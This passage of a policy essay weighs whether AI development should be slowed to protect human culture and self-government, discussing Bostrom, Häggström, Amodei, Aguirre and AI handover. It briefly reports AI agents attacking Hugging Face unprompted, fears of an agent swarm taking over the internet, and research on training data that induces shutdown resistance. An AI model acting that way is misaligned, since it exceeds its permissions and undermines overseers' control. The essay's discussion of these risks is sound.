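In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts readers will remember the limits of Bostrom's calculation. He is infuriated by what he calls a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom's bold claim would be that we should move quickly towards superintelligence, and his modest one that he has only calculated what follows from a certain view. Häggström thinks Bostrom must take responsibility for publishing this calculation first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come.

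There is some truth to this. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but he also says the appropriate comparison is with surgery, without adding "if only existing people count". In the online version of the paper, he says it becomes "plausible" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while in the other version he says it becomes "clear". When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper in a motte-and-bailey way, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said the same was true of much of his other writing.

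Häggström also objects that the paper mostly counts people's wellbeing instead of their preferences. He cares about future generations, and the model doesn't include this. He expects that an average person would not accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in order to live to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but it is probably a better guess than 95%. In his reply about motte-and-bailey quotation, Bostrom agreed that people have preferences his calculation leaves out. He said their wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

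Häggström's own proposal is informed consent. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches a superintelligence. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom does not mention consent. The surgery comparison makes the omission more noticeable, because surgeons are expected to get their patients' consent before operating.

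One commenter complained that the surgery comparison ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that we can still study the risks to help him make it. He expects the real decision about AI development to come from processes that are neither morally optimal nor fully legitimate, so he is more interested in how people should try to influence them. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it isn't much of an argument against asking for consent, which he could also support.

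Even if launching AI required consent by vote, voters would still have to weigh humanity's future against their own. A majority of healthy young people could choose a delay that many old and sick people would not survive and had not consented to. If the majority chose to launch instead, those who voted against it would not have consented to the risk. People not yet born could not vote, so their interests, and the survival of any language or music they might have inherited, would depend on how much today's voters cared about them.

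## What the concern would change in AI development

Many of the steps AI developers could take to protect human culture are ones they should take anyway to keep people alive. A pandemic that killed everyone would also end human culture, so both concerns support testing whether an AI system could help someone make a deadly virus. Concern for the valued features of humanity changes a decision only if it supports a step that concern for lives does not, or if it justifies giving up more for the same precaution.

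### When a safe AI governs everyone

Both concerns support letting outsiders inspect AI companies, because catching a model trying to gain power would protect lives and self-government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that each leading company give independent evaluators much the same access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this access, but thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have not fully provided it, because it is expensive and they have trade secrets to protect.

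The two concerns differ on *handover*, in which people survive but let an AI direct their future. Teslo is alarmed by how common this vision is among people in San Francisco who want humanity to survive, and reads Scott Alexander as favouring a version of it. Alexander would rather let a godlike AI choose a direction for itself and for humanity, if people had built one and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever be sure such an AI was benevolent.

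But if they could be sure, and were right, the result could resemble the first of the two futures described at the start, in which people live long, contented lives without parliaments. Someone who cares only about lives might even oppose keeping people in charge, since human governments start wars. But someone who thinks self-government is valuable for its own sake would object even if the AI never harmed anyone.

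A supporter of handover could answer that a fully aligned AI would know how much people like to govern themselves and would leave most decisions to them. That would be a better future, but people would govern themselves only as long as the AI allowed it.

Teslo also asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play. Even a unanimous vote for handover would bind people not yet born, who could reverse it only if the AI let them. Repeating the vote every ten years would avoid this problem, but an AI that had to leave office whenever it lost would be more like a very good civil servant than a ruler.

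### The grounds of the public statements

Public calls to slow AI down rarely dwell on the possible loss of human culture and traits, because most are mainly about safety. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement warning that AI companies may be close to automating their own research. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and OpenAI and Anthropic have since endorsed the statement (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

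The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Their reason, quoted in Reece (2026), was that society may need time "to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight", so someone who cared only about saving lives could also have signed.

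Amodei gives two safety reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He adds more briefly that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has also spoken of giving society time to "harden around" new capabilities, which sounds more like defending against attacks than protecting culture.

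The Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (plex, 2025, *Statement on Superintelligence*). The second condition goes beyond safety, because the public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. A short introduction to the statement mentions possible losses of freedom, dignity and control alongside extinction, and Fortune (2025) reports that the signatories were also worried about economic displacement and civil liberties.

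The physicist Anthony Aguirre had already combined the two concerns in *Keep The Future Human*, published in March 2025. On safety, he asks how we can trust any organization to control systems it can't predict or understand. He also fears that these systems could outcompete "humanity itself", and he wants AI to remain a tool instead of becoming a new species that replaces us. He does not rule out going further one day, if there are strong safety guarantees and people around the world have discussed it.

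In a January 2025 note on AI, the Vatican starts from the idea that people have dignity because God created them in his image, not because of their skills or achievements. It teaches that AI should complement human intelligence without replacing it. On this view, the victims of the Stupid Virus would have lost the capacities that Frick values in humanity but none of their dignity.

Teslo's concerns extend furthest beyond safety. She warns that even the futures people imagine as good may preserve much less of what we love about being human than we expect. She asks what democracy would mean after a handover, and how people would remain useful to one another if they no longer had to work.

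Most of these texts emphasize safety, which is not surprising, since people who disagree about what makes human life valuable can still agree that they don't want a swarm of machines to take over the internet. The texts are therefore weak evidence of how much their signatories care about culture. Someone who cares about it a great deal may still choose the argument that will persuade the most people.

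### How fast to go

Someone who only wants to save lives has no reason to keep delaying AI once it is safe enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. But he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks it is possible to build it safely. Thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. People who value self-government could say yes even if they were sure AI was safe.

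One concrete measure is to spread the development of superintelligence over about ten years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), supporters of such a plan want the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" so that development does not happen in a single year. They worry about losing control of AI, but also that governments would have too little time to make policy and that a few countries and companies would gain too much power. Either of these last two outcomes would be bad for self-government even if nobody died.

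Extra time helps only if people use it. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. To protect culture, legislatures could spend an extra year deciding which public offices an AI may hold, and schools could work out what to teach children whose homework a machine can do. But the year would achieve nothing if they only started thinking about these questions once the AI arrived.

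Patients would bear most of the harm from slowing AI development. If faster AI could prevent 1% of the world's deaths (a figure made up for illustration), each year of delay would mean about 620,000 more deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. AI companies and their investors would lose income too, though they could bear it more easily.

A slowdown also needs governments to agree. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Agreement matters for self-government as well as safety, because democracies that slowed down alone to protect self-government might lose it if a dictatorship overtook them.

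The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei's proposed response to slow governments is for companies to set common standards voluntarily while legislators work on laws. This is sensible if the only aim is to prevent accidents, but it fits awkwardly with the aim of self-government, because the pace would depend on a few companies that voters didn't choose.

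### Tools or agents

Suppose a town has to cut its budget. An AI tool could show the councillors what would happen if they closed the library or raised parking charges, leaving them to debate and vote. An AI agent could negotiate with the suppliers, choose the cuts and carry them out overnight. Either might produce a good budget, but the town would be governing itself only if it used the tool.

In the chapter *Engineering the future*, which covers what to build instead of superintelligence, Aguirre recommends closing the "gates" to uncontrollable superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people. Developers would still build many other kinds of AI. His concrete measures are hard limits on computing power, stricter liability and comprehensive safety standards, all of which he thinks are already technically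 possible.

Concern for lives supports much of this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could act without asking anyone, which made the attack possible. A tool that only answers questions is less likely to surprise its owner like that. If researchers learned to make agents perfectly reliable, someone who cared only about lives would drop the limits, but anyone who cared about self-government would still want councillors to choose the cuts.

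A limit on computing power would reduce developers' sales and leave their customers with more work to do themselves. Patients might also wait longer for new drugs, because an agent that designs and runs thousands of experiments without waiting for a scientist's approval could find a drug sooner than a tool that has to wait for it. The chapter's promise of "all of the benefits without the risks" if AI remains a human tool therefore seems too optimistic.

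Keeping AI a tool would also do less for culture than for self-government. A songwriter who accepts every line an AI tool suggests may still end up writing the same songs as everyone else. Some autonomous agents, meanwhile, don't threaten anything people value. Hardly anyone would miss human control of traffic lights, for example. It therefore makes more sense to ask which tasks people should keep than to restrict AI autonomy everywhere.

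### What to train into AI systems

Two equally safe AI systems can have different effects on the people who use them. Suppose a councillor asks her assistant how to vote on closing the library. One assistant tells her to vote for closure. Another lays out the arguments, tells her which facts are uncertain and asks what matters most to her. Neither will hurt anyone, so concern for lives gives little reason to prefer either. But if thousands of councillors use the first assistant, its developer may end up with more influence over libraries than any political party has.

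Developers could train AI systems to help people with political and moral decisions without making the decisions for them, and publish tests of whether the systems do this. The tests would cost developers little. The greater burden would fall on users, many of whom would prefer a quick answer, and a company whose assistant kept asking questions might lose them to a rival. A town's residents could also suffer if a councillor, left to decide for herself, voted badly. The rule should be narrow, since someone who asks how much paracetamol is safe needs a direct answer.

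Developers would also have to consider what their systems tell people about humanity's future. A system could persuade everyone not to have children, as the superintelligence does in Torres's example. Someone who wants humanity to continue would want AI systems to discuss human extinction fairly when asked, but not to campaign for it. That person should probably not want them to campaign against it either, since an opinion that people hold only because a machine kept repeating it reflects little human moral reasoning.

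Any such attitude may be hard to train reliably. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that produced 6,575 small training datasets that read like ordinary material but changed a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. The search targeted eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and one labelled "pro_trisolarans", presumably after the aliens who set out to conquer Earth in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. When 21 machine-learning researchers read some of the data, they correctly predicted a side effect 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

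Ye and colleagues searched using a small model, though 72% of the datasets had the same side effect on all five other models they tried. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. So the paper does not show that ordinary training will turn AI systems against humanity. But it does suggest that developers can't confirm a model's attitudes by reading its training data and need to test the finished model too.

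### What to keep for people

Concern for lives already gives a reason to keep some work in human hands. If an AI runs the electricity grid, a city needs engineers who can restart the grid when the AI fails, just as an airline wants pilots who can land without the autopilot. This reason applies only to skills that would matter in an emergency, which excludes skills such as choral singing.

Self-government is a stronger candidate for protection than most jobs. A country could require by law that all its legislators be human and that a majority of them vote for a bill before it becomes law. AI systems could still advise the legislators. Citizens would be worse off whenever the legislators were slower than a machine or made a worse decision, and poorer citizens would probably suffer more, because they depend more on public services.

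Such a law could easily become a formality, for example if an AI drafted a 3,000-page budget and legislators approved it in four minutes. The legislature would need members who understood what they were voting on and sometimes rejected it. The law would therefore require more than it appears to, since schools would have to keep teaching children to argue about justice even if most of them never held office.

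Criminal trials are a harder case. Suppose that human judges reach the wrong verdict in 4% of cases and an AI in only 1% (these figures are also invented). In a country with 100,000 trials a year, keeping human judges would mean 3,000 more wrong verdicts a year, and some innocent people would go to prison so that others could preserve a tradition. Cohen's conservatism would not support keeping the judges, because he put justice first. His conservatism applies better to lawmaking, because people often disagree about what would make a law just, and part of the purpose of self-government is to work this out together.

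A government could support the arts without reserving them for humans. It could pay for music lessons and halls for amateur choirs while leaving people free to listen to music composed by AI. This would cost far less than slowing AI development. It might not be enough if people lost interest in singing, but banning AI music would not restore their interest either.

### Whether governments may take sides

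Many liberals would object to these measures, as they do to Quebec's language laws, because they think the state should stay neutral about how people live. Some citizens would be happy to let machines write their songs and laws, and someone who finds politics tedious may reasonably ask why she should pay taxes to keep it going.

This is a good objection to making people practise the arts. It is less convincing when people cannot each have their own way. A man can let machines choose his meals and music while his neighbour sings in a choir. But they live under the same laws, so if one wants people to make those laws and the other wants an AI to, they can't both get what they want. A government that lets the AI take over is therefore no more neutral than one that stops it.

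Neutrality alone therefore doesn't settle who should make the law, but it gives some reason to keep the decision reversible. If people keep their legislature, they can vote for a handover later, but after a handover they may not be able to reverse it. Habermas gives a similar reason for keeping each generation free to accept or reject what it inherits.

A vote would give the choice more legitimacy, but we know little about how people would vote on this question. A commenter on plex's post cites a poll in which 5% of people supported fast, unregulated development of advanced AI and 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe. These answers support caution about safety, but we can't infer from them whether the same people would refuse a safe AI in order to keep their parliament, or how much they would give up to keep it.

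### Whether we would preserve our flaws

If the British Parliament had built a superintelligence in 1750 and trained it to protect the country's way of life, the AI might have protected the slave trade. Its members valued things we find appalling, and our descendants may well say the same about us. We should have the same worry about training AI systems to preserve what we happen to value now.

The British Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807, after protecting it for more than a century, because people inside and outside Parliament had begun to argue, organize and vote differently. Moral reasoning and self-government are valued partly because they let people correct their mistakes. An AI that protected them would be much less likely to freeze present opinions than one that protected the opinions themselves.

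This answer is incomplete, because enslaved people had to wait for Parliament to abolish slavery, and many died first. A kind and powerful AI might have freed them at once. Defenders of human self-government have to admit that it has sometimes been terrible for the people it excluded. But constitutional courts already limit what legislatures may do to minorities, and a country could let AI systems help enforce basic rights without letting them decide everything else.

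Giving each protection an end date would also help. For example, a law that only people may sit in the legislature could lapse after 20 years unless voters renewed it. This would not satisfy someone who wants to guarantee self-government forever, but a permanent guarantee would itself limit self-government by preventing later voters from changing the law.

### Who gets to choose

Someone still has to decide which features matter. People can easily agree on language, art and self-government in general, but they disagree about the specifics. A cantor may care most about her melodies and a teenager about video games, and neither is obviously wrong. Giving the choice to a committee of engineers in San Francisco would be hard to defend, and most non-Catholics would find the Vatican no more acceptable.

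Leaving AI as it is would also affect culture. If hundreds of millions of people ask the same assistant what to read or how to celebrate a birthday, its developer influences what they do, even without meaning to. When an assistant suggested Christmas to Indian writers who were describing a festival, presumably nobody at the company had decided that Christmas was more important than Diwali. If no one is entitled to make such choices for everyone else, AI companies aren't entitled to make them either.

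We may not need a single list of what to preserve. UNESCO's heritage convention leaves much of the choice about what counts as heritage to the communities themselves. Developers could similarly let communities correct how AI systems represent their languages and customs. This would take time and money, and it would not resolve disputes within a community, such as when older members want to preserve a ritual that younger ones think demeans women.

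Self-government is a special case because people need it to argue about everything else on the list. Even if there were a correct answer about which parts of human life are worth keeping, people would probably have to work it out themselves before they could regard it as their own. That is a reason to make protecting their ability to argue about it the first priority, even if nobody knows what they will conclude.

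### The patients who would wait

A woman who will die of cancer next year gains nothing if self-government survives into the next century. If developers delay a cure to protect it, they harm her mostly for the benefit of people who are healthier or not yet born, perhaps without anyone having asked her. This seems to me the most serious objection, because her loss is certain and severe, while the loss of self-government is speculative.

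Most of the measures described above would not delay her treatment, though. A law about who may sit in the legislature, training assistants to help councillors think, and paying for music lessons would not postpone any drug. Aguirre's plan would allow medical AI as long as people stayed in control of it. Governments could also spend more on ordinary medical research during a slowdown, which would help some of the people who had to wait.

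The conflict remains if the fastest way to a cure is a general and autonomous AI of the kind Aguirre wants to prohibit. Developers might let hospitals and laboratories use the system while the law kept it out of government. If no law could confine it to medicine, that would suggest people had already lost control of it. Someone who cared only about saving lives would then have reason to wait as well.

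Developers would find it harder to know what to do about a system that stayed under control but was so useful that voters kept giving it more power until they had nothing left to decide. Holding it back would protect self-government from the voters' own choices. Developers could offer the woman with cancer early access to any medical tools they already had, but they would struggle to explain to her why she should wait for the rest.
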